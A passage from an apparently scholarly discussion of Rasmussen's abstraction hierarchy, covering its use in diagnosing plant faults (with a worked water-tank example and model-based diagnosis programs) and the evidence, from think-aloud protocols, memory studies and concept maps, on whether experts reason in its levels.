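Lind then adds lubrication. Oil gives the wheel no energy, but the gears need it to turn, so he represents its support with a different link, called "enable". The abstraction hierarchy would use the same means-ends link for the water and the oil. The distinction helps someone tracing a fault, because a shortage of water and a lack of oil can both slow the stone, but in different ways.

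All three structures of the mill are flows of mass or energy, so Rasmussen's scheme would put them all at the level of abstract function, where Rasmussen and Lind placed flow models in 1982. But the structures are also related to one another as means and ends. If a level is defined as the means to the level above it, the mill has three levels where the standard scheme has one. This gives some support to Lind's objection to a fixed number of levels.

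Flow models also have gaps. The water mill model doesn't include the locations of parts, so it couldn't be used to spot that two pumps stand in the same flooded room. The method also needs something that flows. Sources and sinks would be little help in describing how the nurses in the intensive care study weighed one patient's recovery against the admission of two others. Lind designed the method for industrial processes and has applied it only to them. He hasn't abandoned the idea behind the hierarchy. Lind and Zhang (2014), in *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and Its Application for NPP*, argue that models for diagnosing faults in nuclear plants need levels of abstraction that reflect knowledge about goals and functions.

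### Replies and repairs

Vicente and Rasmussen had offered one reply to Lind in 1992, when they held that the number of levels varies between domains. Vicente still held this view in 1999, but Naikar and colleagues report that Rasmussen abandoned it. He had at one stage suspected that the five levels might be an artefact of thermodynamic systems, but he later became convinced that they were conceptually necessary and sufficient. Most published hierarchies have five levels and a few have three or four. This doesn't show that five levels are necessary, since analysts may use five simply because Rasmussen did.

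Vicente's position also needs a rule for choosing the number of levels. Without one, an analyst could always fix a poor fit by adding a level. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that no explicit process exists and outline one. The analyst collects the concepts that workers use, from documents, interviews and recordings of people thinking aloud, and sorts them into levels by asking "how" and "why" questions. This is practical, but it makes the levels depend on how the current staff think, and staff can be wrong about how their plant works. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted to begin with the system itself.

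Ham (2015), in *Modelling work domain knowledge*, tries to give analysts clearer guidance on the upper levels, where it is hardest to know what to write. He sets out a procedure for combining the hierarchy with living systems theory, a general account of the subsystems that any living system needs to process matter, energy and information. He applies the procedure to a simplified secondary cooling system of a nuclear plant. Ham warns that the method may be useful only for engineering systems and would be hard to apply where human activity dominates. This limit matches Lind's prediction that a clearer method would apply to fewer systems.

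Amelink encountered the problem when he applied the hierarchy to the Total Energy Control System, an automatic flight controller from the 1970s and 1980s that divides work between throttle and elevator in the same way as his analysis of landing. This was difficult even though the controller's designers had worked in a way that resembled work domain analysis. He had to search for an interpretation of the levels, and he had to group functions into larger ones as well as link them as means and ends. Putting every function in a single hierarchy obscured the energy principles among the other constraints, but grouping functions to show those principles hid other parts of the design.

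Amelink gave each control problem its own abstraction hierarchy and nested one inside another. For a small unmanned aircraft, the nested problems ranged from keeping the aircraft flying, through navigation, to completing a mission. This partly answers Lind's complaint about control systems, because an automated function at one stage becomes part of the equipment for the next. Amelink supported the approach with four worked examples but did not test it experimentally. He also concluded that the hierarchy can organise knowledge about a system but cannot represent the knowledge itself, which is a more modest claim than calling it a model of the plant.

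### Whether two analysts build the same hierarchy

If the definitions are as loose as Lind thought, analysts working separately should produce different hierarchies. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, compared two models of military command and control that different teams had built independently. The three researchers knew of no earlier published comparison of models of similar systems, although the hierarchy was by then 25 years old. The two models had similar content and similar types of entry, and the researchers took this as evidence that the method can capture the basic purposes and constraints of such work.

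The models differed in scope and detail, as one would expect, but also in how they treated sensors, how far they integrated everything into one model, and how they represented some abstract constraints. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, a conference paper on what appears to be the same two models, reports that the systems were naval combat vessels and that the people comparing the models had built them. One analysis used a single model for the ship, the sea and the vessels it might meet, and the other used a model in several parts.

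Two models are very little evidence, and because they described different ships, some of the differences may come from the ships rather than the analysts. A stricter test would have several analysts model the same plant from the same documents. Still, the disagreements are close to the problems Lind saw with the abstract constraints and with the boundary between a process and the equipment that measures and controls it.

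Whether a hierarchy includes sensors can affect what an operator sees. At Three Mile Island, a valve's indicator light did not match the valve's actual state, which misled the crew. A hierarchy that includes the valve but omits the light cannot represent this mismatch, so a display based on it could mislead operators in the same way.

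## Using the levels to diagnose a fault nobody foresaw

Vicente and Rasmussen argue that operators can diagnose an unforeseen fault by comparing the plant with a description of how it behaves when nothing has failed.

### The argument from constraints

Their argument has five steps:

1. While a system works as intended, its constraints hold.
2. A fault changes the system's structure or functioning, so at least one constraint stops holding.
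3. Nobody can know beforehand which constraint that will be.
4. To see that a constraint has broken, an operator needs the value of every variable in it.
5. A display should therefore show all the constraints that matter to the system's goals, with all their variables.

By definition, a working system satisfies its constraints. A leaking tank still obeys the conservation of mass, but it no longer fits the equation that engineers wrote for a tank with one inlet and one outlet, because water also leaves through the leak.

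Some faults, like the seized standby pump, break no constraint at first, so the claim that every fault breaks one is too strong. If a heater jams at 1,260 kilowatts while the operator wants that output, every equation still holds. The fault shows only when somebody tries to turn the heater down.

Nobody can know in advance which constraint an unanticipated event will break, so an operator needs to be able to check all of them. Checking a constraint generally requires measuring every variable in its equation. If an operator knows a tank's inflow and outflow but not how fast it is filling, some rate of filling will always make the mass balance come out right, so the operator can't tell whether the balance has broken. An operator can sometimes do without a measurement by working out the missing value from another constraint that shares the variable.

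The five steps don't fully support the conclusion. Vicente and Rasmussen write that a display of all the constraints would let operators detect a broken one and so diagnose the abnormality directly, but several faults can break the same constraint. They also concede that operators may overlook or misread what a display shows. The steps don't require a hierarchy either, since a plain list of equations would satisfy them. The levels help a designer find the constraints and give the operator an order in which to check them.

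A designer can instead start from the operator's work. Mitchell and Miller's operator function model breaks an operator's functions down into tasks and actions, and the designer displays what each task requires. Engineers have applied it to a manufacturing system and to satellite ground control. Vicente and Rasmussen regard the model as suited to predictable work and complementary to the abstraction hierarchy. An unforeseen fault creates tasks that are not in the model, whereas the plant's balances do not depend on the operator's tasks.

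### Two kilograms a second go missing

A hypothetical water tank, like those in DURESS but larger, holds 1,000 kilograms of water at 40°C. The incoming water is at 10°C, and the heater supplies 1,260 kilowatts. The inflow meter reads 10 kilograms a second and the outflow meter reads 7, so the tank should be gaining 3 kilograms a second. The level gauge shows it gaining only 1.

Each of these readings is normal, and an alarm on any one of them would not go off. Only the mass balance shows the discrepancy of 2 kilograms a second. It doesn't show where the mass went, or whether any was lost at all, since one of the instruments may be wrong.

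The energy balance narrows this down. If 10 kilograms a second really enter the tank, then, with c rounded to 4.2,

M c dT/dt = 10 × 4.2 × (10 − 40) + 1,260 = 0

and the temperature should hold steady. A leak from the tank leaves it steady, as any outflow does. But if the inflow meter reads 2 kilograms a second too high, only 8 kilograms of cold water enter each second, and the heater supplies more than they need:

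M c dT/dt = 8 × 4.2 × (10 − 40) + 1,260 = 252 kilowatts

Warming the whole tank by one degree takes 4,200 kilojoules, so the temperature rises by 0.06 degrees a second. The rise slows as the tank warms, but after a minute it reaches nearly three degrees, which an ordinary thermometer will show. The table lists five single faults that fit the flow and level readings.

| Possible fault | What the water is doing | Temperature |
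|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks 2 kg/s | 10 kg/s enter, 7 leave by the outlet, 2 escape | Steady |
| The outflow meter reads 2 kg/s too low | 10 kg/s enter, 9 leave | Steady |
| The level gauge shows a third of the true gain | 10 kg/s enter, 7 leave, and the tank gains 3 | Steady |
| The inflow meter reads 2 kg/s too high | 8 kg/s enter, 7 leave | Rises by 0.06 degrees a second |
| The inlet pipe leaks 2 kg/s after the meter | 8 kg/s reach the tank, 7 leave | Rises by 0.06 degrees a second |

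Suppose the temperature stays at 40°C. The operator can then rule out a fault in the inflow meter or the inlet pipe, but cannot tell from the readings whether the tank is leaking or the outflow meter is reading low. In both cases, 9 kilograms leave the tank every second and the outflow meter registers 7.

The operator could close the outlet valve for a moment and watch the result. A sound tank should gain 10 kilograms a second and a leaking one 8, while the faulty gauge would show a gain of about 3. This test interrupts the users' supply, and it can mislead. If the leak is in the outlet pipe between the valve and the meter, closing the valve stops the leak, and the tank gains 10 kilograms a second just as it would if only the meter were wrong. Someone then has to look for water on the floor, and needs to know where the pipe runs. That knowledge belongs to the level of physical form.

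The same tank shows how an operator can sometimes do without a measurement. If the plant had no inflow meter, a steady temperature would imply an inflow of 1,260 / (4.2 × 30), or 10 kilograms a second, and the operator could use that figure in the mass balance. The diagnosis would then be less certain, because a heater that gave 252 kilowatts less than its reading would look like 2 kilograms a second of missing water.

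### Acting before finding the cause

Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, recommend that operators start at the top of the hierarchy in an emergency. The operators first judge the consequences for safety and production, and decide whether to switch the plant to a safer state, such as standby or shutdown. Then they consider whether they can counteract the disturbance by using the plant's functions and equipment differently. They generally look for the root cause last, although knowing it can help them understand the situation.

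The tank's temperature is rising and would eventually settle at 47.5°C, too hot for users who want 40°C. Cutting the heater to 1,008 kilowatts would bring it to 40°C instead. This works whether the inflow meter is wrong or the inlet pipe leaks, so the operator can do it without knowing which. The decision uses three levels: the users' demand sets the target temperature, the energy balance gives the power required, and the heater's range determines whether the operator can set it that low.

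The fault may also be more urgent than the tank's behaviour suggests. With a leak of 2 kilograms a second, the users still get the water they want, but more than seven tonnes an hour spills onto the floor. Whether the operator should stop the plant depends on what else is in the room.

### Searching from the top down

When operators do look for a cause, the hierarchy can shorten the search. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a technician repairing a television. The technician first considers the set's general functions, finds that the power supply has failed, and then examines only the components involved in supplying power.

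Working down through the levels can greatly reduce the number of checks needed to find a fault. Suppose a device has five main functions, each of which depends on five lesser ones, and so on over four levels, with 625 components at the bottom. If one component has failed, a technician who tests them one at a time needs up to 625 checks, and about 313 on average. Starting at the top and following the fault down takes at most five checks at each level, or 20 altogether. A fifth level would increase the number of components to 3,125 but raise the maximum number of checks to only 25.

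A similar result holds for computer programs that make plans. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that a program that plans in outline before filling in the details can reduce an exponential search to a linear one, under assumptions that "would be difficult to guarantee in general".

Any tree narrows the search by the same arithmetic, including one that divides the television into circuit boards and the boards into parts. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that means-ends links also direct the search, because the branch below a failed function contains the components that serve it. If the television has no sound, a list of which parts sit on which board doesn't show the technician where to begin. A function is also easier to test than a board, because the technician knows what a power supply should deliver, while it is harder to say what a circuit board as a whole should do.

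This is not the shortest possible search. *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) recommends tests that cut the remaining possibilities in half, which would take a technician from 625 components to one in at most ten tests. But somebody has to devise tests that divide the components so evenly, whereas the hierarchy already provides the questions to ask. Both methods describe how a person could search, but the technicians Rasmussen recorded mostly relied on routine checks.

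### When the saving fails

The count of 20 checks assumes that each component serves one function, that only one has failed, and that the technician judges every function correctly. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, reviewed diagnostic programs and found that a hierarchy is especially useful when it is strict and there is a single fault. Clearing a unit then clears everything inside it. Two of the programs handled about 2,000 and 10,000 components, largely because the connections in those systems were sparse and ran mostly in one direction.

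Means-ends links are rarely so simple. In the smaller water plant, holding the temperature with a jammed heater took about 2.4 kilograms a second from the pump. A worn pump that can deliver only 2 would still meet the users' demand, but it couldn't hold the temperature. An operator who ruled out the pump because the supply was adequate would then be unable to explain why the tank was too hot.

Several faults at once add fewer checks than one might expect. Finding two failed components under different main functions takes at most 35 checks, as long as the technician follows both branches. The greater problem is that one fault can hide another. Suppose the inflow meter reads 2 kilograms a second too high and the heater gives 1,008 kilowatts when its reading is 1,260. The temperature holds steady and every reading is the same as for a leaking tank, so an operator who assumes a single fault will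 look for a nonexistent leak.

A technician may also judge a function healthy when it isn't. MIT's lecture slides *Model Based Reasoning* (2006) warn against clearing a component because it contributed to a correct result, since the inputs may simply not have exposed the fault. The jammed heater, for example, passes inspection until somebody needs a different power. The chance of such a mistake grows with each level the technician works down. If a technician recognises a faulty function nine times in ten, the chance of doing so at all four levels is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the remaining third of cases, the technician has to recheck functions that seemed to be working, which uses up much of the saving.

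### Programs that reason from correct function

Engineers have also written programs that diagnose faults from a model of how a device should work. These programs are a useful test of the constraint argument because they contain only the knowledge people put into them.

Hamscher and Davis explain one such method with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives a 3 and a 2 and should produce 6. Adder 1 adds the results of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 adds those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both sums should be 12. Adder 2 gives 12, but adder 1 gives 10. Adder 1 and multipliers 1 and 2 all contribute to the wrong sum.

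The program examines each suspect by "constraint suspension". It drops the rule for that part, keeps the rules for all the others, and works out what the part must have done:

- Adder 1 could have added 6 and 6 and produced 10.
- Multiplier 1 could have multiplied 3 by 2 and produced 4.
- Multiplier 2 would have to have produced 4 to explain the sum of 10, and 6 to explain the sum of 12. It cannot have done both, so the program clears it.

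The program doesn't need a list of the ways a multiplier can fail, and it also works out how each remaining suspect must be malfunctioning. But it rules out multiplier 2 only by assuming that there is a single fault. If multiplier 2 produced 4 and multiplier 3 produced 8, the sums would again be 10 and 12. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program for such cases, the general diagnostic engine. As Hamscher and Davis explain, programs of this kind find groups of parts that cannot all be working, then look for the smallest combinations that include at least one part from every group.

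Davis described a harder case, in which his program diagnosed a circuit that adds six-digit binary numbers. The circuit gave 36 instead of 40 for 21 plus 19, and the program found three parts that could each explain the error. A second test, 1 plus 19, gave 4 instead of 20. Two parts could explain that result, but neither was among the first three, so no single failed part could account for both errors.

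The program then dropped the assumption that the wiring matched the diagram, and checked whether a splash of solder could have joined two neighbouring pins. In this type of circuit, such a bridge forces both pins to 0 whenever either should be 0. The program looked for pairs of points that could have pulled each other to 0 in the two tests. It found two pairs, but neither was adjacent on the board. Using a more detailed description of the circuit, it found four pairs, two of them adjacent. Two more test additions, which Davis chose by hand, showed which of the two adjacent pairs was bridged.

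A solder bridge is a tiny change to the board, but it connects two points that are far apart in a diagram of the circuit's functions. A technician who kept strictly to one functional branch would have missed it. The water missing from the tank may be hard to trace for the same reason, since a leak is also a connection that no drawing shows. Such faults are a good reason to include physical form in the hierarchy, and to return to it when a search through the functions ends in a contradiction.

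Vicente and Rasmussen cite Davis's program as one that can diagnose events nobody built into it. That is true of particular faults, but somebody still had to specify that neighbouring pins can join (a "bridge") and what happens when they do. Davis saw that a program cannot diagnose a whole class of faults if it leaves out one way parts can affect one another, but that if it includes every way, almost any part could be the cause of any symptom. His answer was to start with the simplest assumptions and drop them one at a time, allowing first for bridges and much later for errors in assembly and design. His longer account, *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984), calls this the "progressive relaxation of underlying assumptions".

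Control theorists apply the idea to continuous quantities. They calculate what a model of the working plant predicts, subtract what the instruments show, and examine the difference, or residual. The tank has one residual for mass and one for energy:

mass residual = F_in − F_out − dM/dt

energy residual = F_in c (T_in − T) + Q − M c dT/dt

The mass and energy residuals should both be close to zero in a working tank. A leak gives a mass residual of 2 kilograms a second and an energy residual of zero. An inflow meter that reads too high gives a mass residual of 2 kilograms a second and an energy residual of −252 kilowatts. A heater that delivers 252 kilowatts less than its reading gives a mass residual of zero and an energy residual of +252 kilowatts. A program can calculate both residuals every second and match the pattern to a class of fault.

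According to Vicente and Rasmussen, control theorists have tried to automate detection, diagnosis and compensation, while a display based on the abstraction hierarchy leaves all three to the operator. Fatigue doesn't affect a program that checks balances, but an operator can walk over to the tank and may remember that someone replaced the outflow meter that morning.

### Missing knowledge, poor readings and too little time

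An operator can compare the plant only with constraints that somebody has written down. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that their approach works only as far as designers understand the system. Operators may not be told even what the designers do understand. Rasmussen and Goodstein observe that manuals usually explain how equipment behaves, but seldom why the designers chose it. Operators may need that reason in a crisis, such as when deciding whether to override an interlock, a device that blocks an action under certain conditions. By then the engineer who knew it may have changed jobs, and someone has to search the minutes of old project meetings.

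Noisy instruments and inexact models are a further problem, because they keep the balances from coming out exact even in a healthy plant. If each flowmeter in the tank example can be wrong by 2%, the two together can produce a false discrepancy of about 0.34 kilograms a second. A real leak of 0.3 kilograms a second could therefore go unnoticed, although it loses more than a tonne an hour. An operator who reacted to smaller discrepancies would find more leaks but also chase more that didn't exist. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen thought that only experiments could establish how well people perform with such uncertain displays.

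Engineers can sometimes calculate a variable that has no sensor from other variables, as with the tank's inflow, but not always. Hamscher and Davis describe a memory chip with 1,024 one-bit words, of which a tester can read only one at a time. When a device's behaviour depends on earlier states that nobody recorded, several faults may fit the evidence equally well. Hamscher and Davis advise modellers to stop adding detail where the available measurements could not distinguish two faults, or where the repair would be the same. The tank's leak and its faulty meter need different repairs, so it is worth sending someone to look.

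Reasoning from balances also takes time. Rasmussen and Goodstein accept that some events develop too fast, or have consequences too serious, for designers to leave the response to people, so automatic equipment has to shut the plant down. But designers rarely trust this equipment completely, and they tell operators to step in if it fails. To know when to step in, operators still need the same knowledge of the plant, including the reasons for the protection system, and they have to apply it quickly.

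Finally, an operator may know exactly what is wrong and still not know what to do, because the hierarchy leaves out actions and the order in which to take them. If the tank is leaking, the operator can see that closing the inlet, turning off the heater and draining the tank would all affect the balances, but must work out from the constraints that the heater has to go off before the water runs out. Rasmussen's accident review suggests that choosing a response is usually the easier part, so this gap may matter less in practice than the others.

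## Whether people think and know in these levels

The abstraction hierarchy can describe a plant correctly even if nobody who runs the plant thinks in its levels. Vicente and Rasmussen made the stronger claim that people do reason within such a hierarchy. From this they predicted that an analyst could match what people say while solving a problem to the levels, and that people's reasoning would start near the top and narrow towards the details. Most of their evidence came from verbal protocols, transcripts of people thinking aloud as they work.

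### Technicians and operators thinking aloud

Rasmussen's best protocols came from the electronics technicians whose fault-finding he described in 1969. He and A. Jensen published a fuller analysis in 1974. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Rasmussen (1976) reports that they analysed 40 protocols in detail and found that the technicians' task could involve two quite different kinds of thinking.

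When taking a reading was unpleasant or risky, the technicians thought carefully about the information they had and related it to how the instrument was built and worked. In ordinary workshop conditions, they typically made many quick judgements in a row, each about a single reading. For this they needed only a mental map of the usual signal routes through electronic circuits, with convenient places to measure and the values to expect there.

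Choosing a routine search over careful reasoning makes sense when readings are quick. If a routine search takes eight readings and reasoning would reduce them to three, then at ten seconds a reading the reasoning saves 50 seconds, which is hardly worthwhile if it takes a minute. If each reading takes ten minutes because the technician has to remove a high-voltage cover, the same reasoning saves 50 minutes.

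The routine searches count against the hierarchy as a general account of how people diagnose faults, but the technicians did not ignore function altogether. *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant* (Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues, 1974) draws on the same investigation and describes an initial "functional search", in which the technician traces the failure to the subsystem with the defective function. The technician may then follow the main flow paths through the subsystem and judge each point as good or bad. A technician with a hunch about the cause can instead use knowledge of how the equipment works to predict what the instruments should show, and compare the prediction with the readings.

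So the technicians seem to have used function mainly to decide where to look. The good-or-bad search that followed has a weakness. As Goodstein and colleagues point out, it relates each reading to the components along the path, not to the balance of flows. A technician searching this way would have found nothing wrong with the earlier tank that was missing 2 kilograms of water a second.

Rasmussen had also collected protocols from operators starting up thermal power stations, and these were much less informative. The operators seldom mentioned an exact instrument reading or a plan. They mostly reported what they already knew about the state of the plant and what they were doing, and explained their reasoning in detail only when an unfamiliar task came up. People may find it hard to keep talking for so long, but Rasmussen thought it more likely that much of the operators' thinking could not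 be put into words. He concluded that protocols could give only intermittent evidence of what a process operator was thinking.

The operators tended to speak at what Rasmussen called a higher level of abstraction, for instance by comparing the plant with its normal or expected state. This supports the hierarchy less than it seems to, because he wrote that description three years before he published the five levels and was using the phrase more loosely. An operator who says the boiler is normal may be thinking about its energy balance, or may only have recognised a familiar pattern of gauge readings.

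Rasmussen in fact distinguished four kinds of mental model in 1976:

- Physical models show where things are, as a map or an anatomical diagram does.
- Functional models contain the laws that relate one variable to another. People can organise them around objects, such as boilers and pumps, or around functions, such as a mass balance or a feedback loop.
- State models are sets of readings that go together in a typical condition, such as normal operation or a power failure.
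- Behavioural models store how familiar things move and change, and support what he called an operator's "process feel".

He found that people used functional models when predicting what a system would do or testing a hypothesis. These models come closest to the later hierarchy, and physical models resemble its bottom level. State models and behavioural models have no obvious place in it, although experienced operators rely on both. So even if people do use the levels, much of what a good operator knows lies outside them.

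### Fitting a transcript to the levels

Vicente and Rasmussen cite several other studies whose records of problem solving fit an abstraction hierarchy. The psychologist Karl Duncker recorded people solving practical problems, Adriaan de Groot recorded world-class chess players, and others studied expert computer programmers. Vicente and Rasmussen say that in virtually all of these studies, people began at a high level and moved down to lower ones.

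The study by Itoh, Yoshimura, Ohtsuka and Masuda is the most relevant because its subjects were nuclear power plant operators, for whom Rasmussen had developed the hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen report that the operators' problem-solving could be mapped onto a hierarchy of their plant. Their summary supports only the claim that such a mapping is possible, because it omits the number of operators, the faults they dealt with and how many remarks did not fit.

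That test is easy to pass, because the five levels run from what a plant is for down to where its valves are, and almost anything an operator might sensibly say about the plant will fit one of them. "The users need more water" fits the top level and "the valve is behind the tank" fits the bottom, however the speaker is thinking. Statements are even easier to fit when the analyst can also choose the levels to suit the domain, as anyone applying them to chess must.

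Movement between levels is better evidence, but chance alone would produce some of it. If a speaker's remarks fell on the five levels at random, with each level equally likely, about half the steps from one remark to the next (13 of the 25 possible pairs) would stay on the same level or move to an adjacent one. A transcript in which half the steps did so would therefore be no better than random.

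Zooming in is less likely to happen by chance, but the speaker may only be dividing the system into smaller parts. A technician who looks at a whole television, then a circuit board, then a transistor also goes from the general to the particular this way. If moving down the levels and moving into smaller parts tend to go together in practice, as Rasmussen and Lind noted, a transcript that does the first will usually do the second as well, and we can't tell from the order of the remarks which one guided the speaker.

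In a stricter test, researchers would fix the levels and coding rules in advance, give the transcripts to coders who didn't know the hypothesis, and compare the fit with that of a rival scheme, such as a parts list or a map of flow paths. Rasmussen acknowledged in 1976 that the protocols of trained operators were hard to analyse without the model he was trying to find. He recommended going back and forth between the protocols and the model, and checking the result with other experimental methods.

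Thinking aloud may also change a person's thinking or describe it inaccurately. Brinkman (1993), in *Verbal protocol accuracy in fault diagnosis*, examined both possibilities by having people diagnose faults while talking, or describe their reasoning afterwards. Takano, Sasou and Yoshimura (1997), in *Structure of operators' mental models in coping with anomalies*, point out that nuclear operators learn to handle anomalies mostly in simulators, which can present only a limited variety of malfunctions. An operator who talks fluently about energy balances during a familiar fault may therefore be repeating a lesson, which would be little evidence of how they would reason about an event nobody had rehearsed.

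Many studies in cognitive science had found that experts organise their knowledge in a "functional hierarchy", and the abstraction hierarchy is one. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote that treating those studies as evidence for Rasmussen's levels would be "going well beyond the data", because the studies had rarely defined exactly what the hierarchy consisted of. They left it to future research to find out whether their more precise version matched what experts know.

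### Remembering the state of a plant

Researchers have also tested experts' memory to try to infer how they organise their knowledge. In the classic experiments, strong chess players who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could reproduce much more of it than weak players, but most of their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The structure of real positions evidently helps strong players remember them.

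Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, looked for the same effect in a simulated plant with heat and flowing water. Experts and novices watched sequences of the plant's behaviour on a display and then recalled its state. Some sequences showed normal operation, some contained a fault, and some showed variables changing in ways that broke the laws of physics. One display showed only the physical components, and the other added functional variables.

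Knowing a system's constraints might help people remember its readings. If 10 kilograms of water flow into a tank each second and 7 flow out, the tank must be gaining 3 kilograms a second. Someone who knows the mass balance can remember two of these figures and work out the third, while a novice has to remember all three. If the tank leaks, the third figure no longer follows from the other two, and if all the figures are random, the mass balance doesn't help.

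Vicente and Wang (1998) developed this reasoning into a general theory, the constraint attunement hypothesis. It holds that experts can remember more than novices when the material contains constraints relevant to their goals. The more such constraints the material contains, the larger the experts' advantage can be, as long as the experts attend to those constraints. Vicente and Wang used the abstraction hierarchy to describe them.

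Vicente and Wang called this a product theory because it predicts how well experts will do from the structure of the material, without specifying how memory works. They argued that existing process theories, which are meant to explain the mental steps, did not adequately account for recall in fields where remembering is a contrived task. Operators, for example, have no reason to memorise a screen of readings in their ordinary work.

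Herbert Simon, who had helped to develop one of those process theories, objected. In *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (2000), he and Gobet traced the dispute partly to a disagreement over whether psychology should emphasise performance or process. They also argued that the hypothesis wasn't new, because the theorists Vicente and Wang criticised had anticipated it, and that current theories did not have the defects Vicente and Wang attributed to them. K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues made a similar case for their own theory, in which experts acquire ways of storing information in long-term memory and retrieving it quickly. Vicente replied to both groups in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis* (2000) and defended the hypothesis as a contribution to understanding expert recall.

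Later experiments did not settle the matter. In *The role of constraints in expert memory*, Gobet and Waters asked 36 chess players of widely differing skill to recall positions that had been randomised in several ways. Under Vicente and Wang's hypothesis, experts should have no advantage when there are no constraints to exploit. Under Gobet and Simon's template theory, strong players should still have one, because they know so many patterns that they will find a few even in a random position. The results fitted template theory and not the hypothesis. A field hockey experiment, in which 24 experts and 24 novices listened to descriptions of play, was more favourable to the hypothesis. Recall depended on expertise, on how much structure the play had, and on whether participants were attending to that structure, and these factors combined as Vicente and Wang had predicted. But the result also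 supported part of template theory.

The two sides largely agree that experts remember structured material better because they know its structure. In a plant, much of that structure consists of constraints, so experts' better recall is good evidence that they know constraints in some form. It doesn't show that they sort the constraints into levels or link them as means and ends, as the abstraction hierarchy does, because an operator who had memorised a thousand typical sets of readings could recall the readings of a normal plant just as well.

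### Explaining a bicycle and a sink

A more direct approach is to ask people how something works and compare the answer with a hierarchy drawn up in advance. Schmidt, Wollermann and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Maps to Assess System Understanding*, did this in Dresden with 24 people aged 19 to 71, using two everyday systems, a bicycle and a sink. They described the bicycle as follows:

| Level | Example from the bicycle |
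|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Moving around |
| Abstract function | Turning the wheels |
| Generalised function | Transmitting motion to the wheels |
| Physical function | Pedals and chain |
| Physical form | Sizes of the sprockets |

Each participant explained one system aloud and the other by drawing a concept map, a diagram in which labelled arrows connect concepts. The researchers varied the pairing of systems with methods and the order of the methods. They supplied 13 concepts for the bicycle and 14 for the sink, and participants could leave concepts out but not add any. Colours marked each concept as a goal, a function, a component or a property. Before starting, participants watched a video that explained the abstraction hierarchy using an aircraft in flight as an example.

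One researcher then turned each spoken explanation into a concept map, keeping the participant's words, and another checked the map against the recording. The researchers split every map into propositions, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "motion transmission is realised by the chain". They classified the relations as functional, structural, temporal, general or other, and marked the functional ones as correct, reversed or false.

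They also scored how closely each map matched a reference map of 14 propositions. The score was the number of connections the two maps shared divided by the number of distinct connections across both maps, so a perfect match scored 1. If a participant drew 14 connections and nine were in the reference map, the two maps would contain 19 distinct connections, and the score would be 9/19, or about 0.47.

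| Average result | Drawn | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 17 min 7 s | 3 min 47 s |
| Propositions | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Functional, as a share of all propositions | 97.4% | 64.6% |
| Correct functional propositions | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| Correct, as a share of functional propositions | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Match with the reference map | 0.49 | 0.41 |

People took more than four times as long to draw an explanation as to speak it, but they produced more correct statements about function when drawing. The functional statements were about equally accurate either way, although Schmidt and colleagues had expected drawing to cause more mistakes. Participants pointed an arrow in the wrong direction more often when drawing and described slightly more false relations when speaking, but neither the pattern of errors nor the match with the reference map differed significantly.

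More than a third of the propositions in participants' speech were not about function. About 18% only linked two things in some general way, 10% concerned structure and 4% concerned the order of events. Participants had just heard about the hierarchy and been asked to use it, so they would presumably have talked about function even less without the instructions. The researchers wonder whether drawing helps people express what they understand or merely helps them follow instructions.

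Spoken explanations could relate more than two concepts at once, but the scoring removed this advantage. One participant explained how different sprocket sizes change the speed at which the wheels turn. The researchers had to cut such explanations into pairs of concepts that no longer made sense separately, and they think they underestimated this man's understanding as a result. The same would happen to the water tank's energy balance. A map of pairs can record that the heater serves the balance, but not that 50% more flow needs 50% more heat. The method therefore tests knowledge of means-ends links much better than knowledge of constraints.

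It also cannot show whether people distinguish all five levels. The colours group abstract and generalised functions together, and the researchers accepted either order for "braking mechanism" and "braking of the wheel" because either could be the more abstract. The bicycle's abstract function, turning the wheels, is not a balance of mass or energy, so a participant could get full marks without thinking about a balance.

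Apparently people can describe accurately how a bicycle works and still connect its parts in a different order from the hierarchy's. When drawing, they produced about 12 correct functional propositions on average, but the score of 0.49 corresponds to only about nine connections shared with the reference map. The researchers had assumed that everyone understood these two systems perfectly at the level of detail required, so they did not take a low match as a sign of ignorance.

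They met the same difficulty in another study, in which apprentice car technicians used 20 to 22 concepts to map how an engine controls its fuel temperature. Apprentices who knew more about the system drew better maps, which suggests that the method measures understanding. But the experts consulted for the study, who explained the system accurately, thought the order of the levels was not the best way to represent how a car works for diagnosis and repair. This is a problem for the view that experts naturally think in Rasmussen's levels, because he drew much of his evidence from the kind of troubleshooting these experts did.

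Schmidt and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people combine information from different levels, but they consider it unclear whether people store their own knowledge in levels joined by means-ends links. Their experiment doesn't settle that question, but it shows that ordinary people can learn to explain a familiar object in these terms after a few minutes of instruction. This is useful for testing and teaching even if people don't normally think that way.

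### One person or a team

Stanton and colleagues (2006) studied teams rather than individuals in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, and found that managers and operators worked at different levels. This difference is expected, since a manager is responsible for what the system delivers and an operator spends the day with particular valves and switches. It doesn't show that either lacks knowledge of the other levels, because a manager who never mentions pumps may have spent ten years repairing them.

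Much of the hierarchy's value is in the links between levels, and a team loses that value if its members know different levels but no one knows how they connect. In the small water plant, a manager may know how much warm water users want and a technician may know the heater's limit, but only someone who knows the energy balance can see that the two conflict.

A team can therefore get by without anyone who knows every level in detail, as long as each person's knowledge overlaps with that of the people working at the levels above and below. An engineer who understands the balance, what users want, and roughly what the heater can do could connect the manager with the technician without knowing where the heater's fuses are.

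The overlap also has to be available in time. At Three Mile Island, the operators had cut back the emergency cooling more than half an hour before the superintendent of technical support arrived and noticed how odd the readings were. Knowledge spread across an organisation can help with a problem that lasts for days, but in the first minutes of an accident only the knowledge of the people on shift is available.

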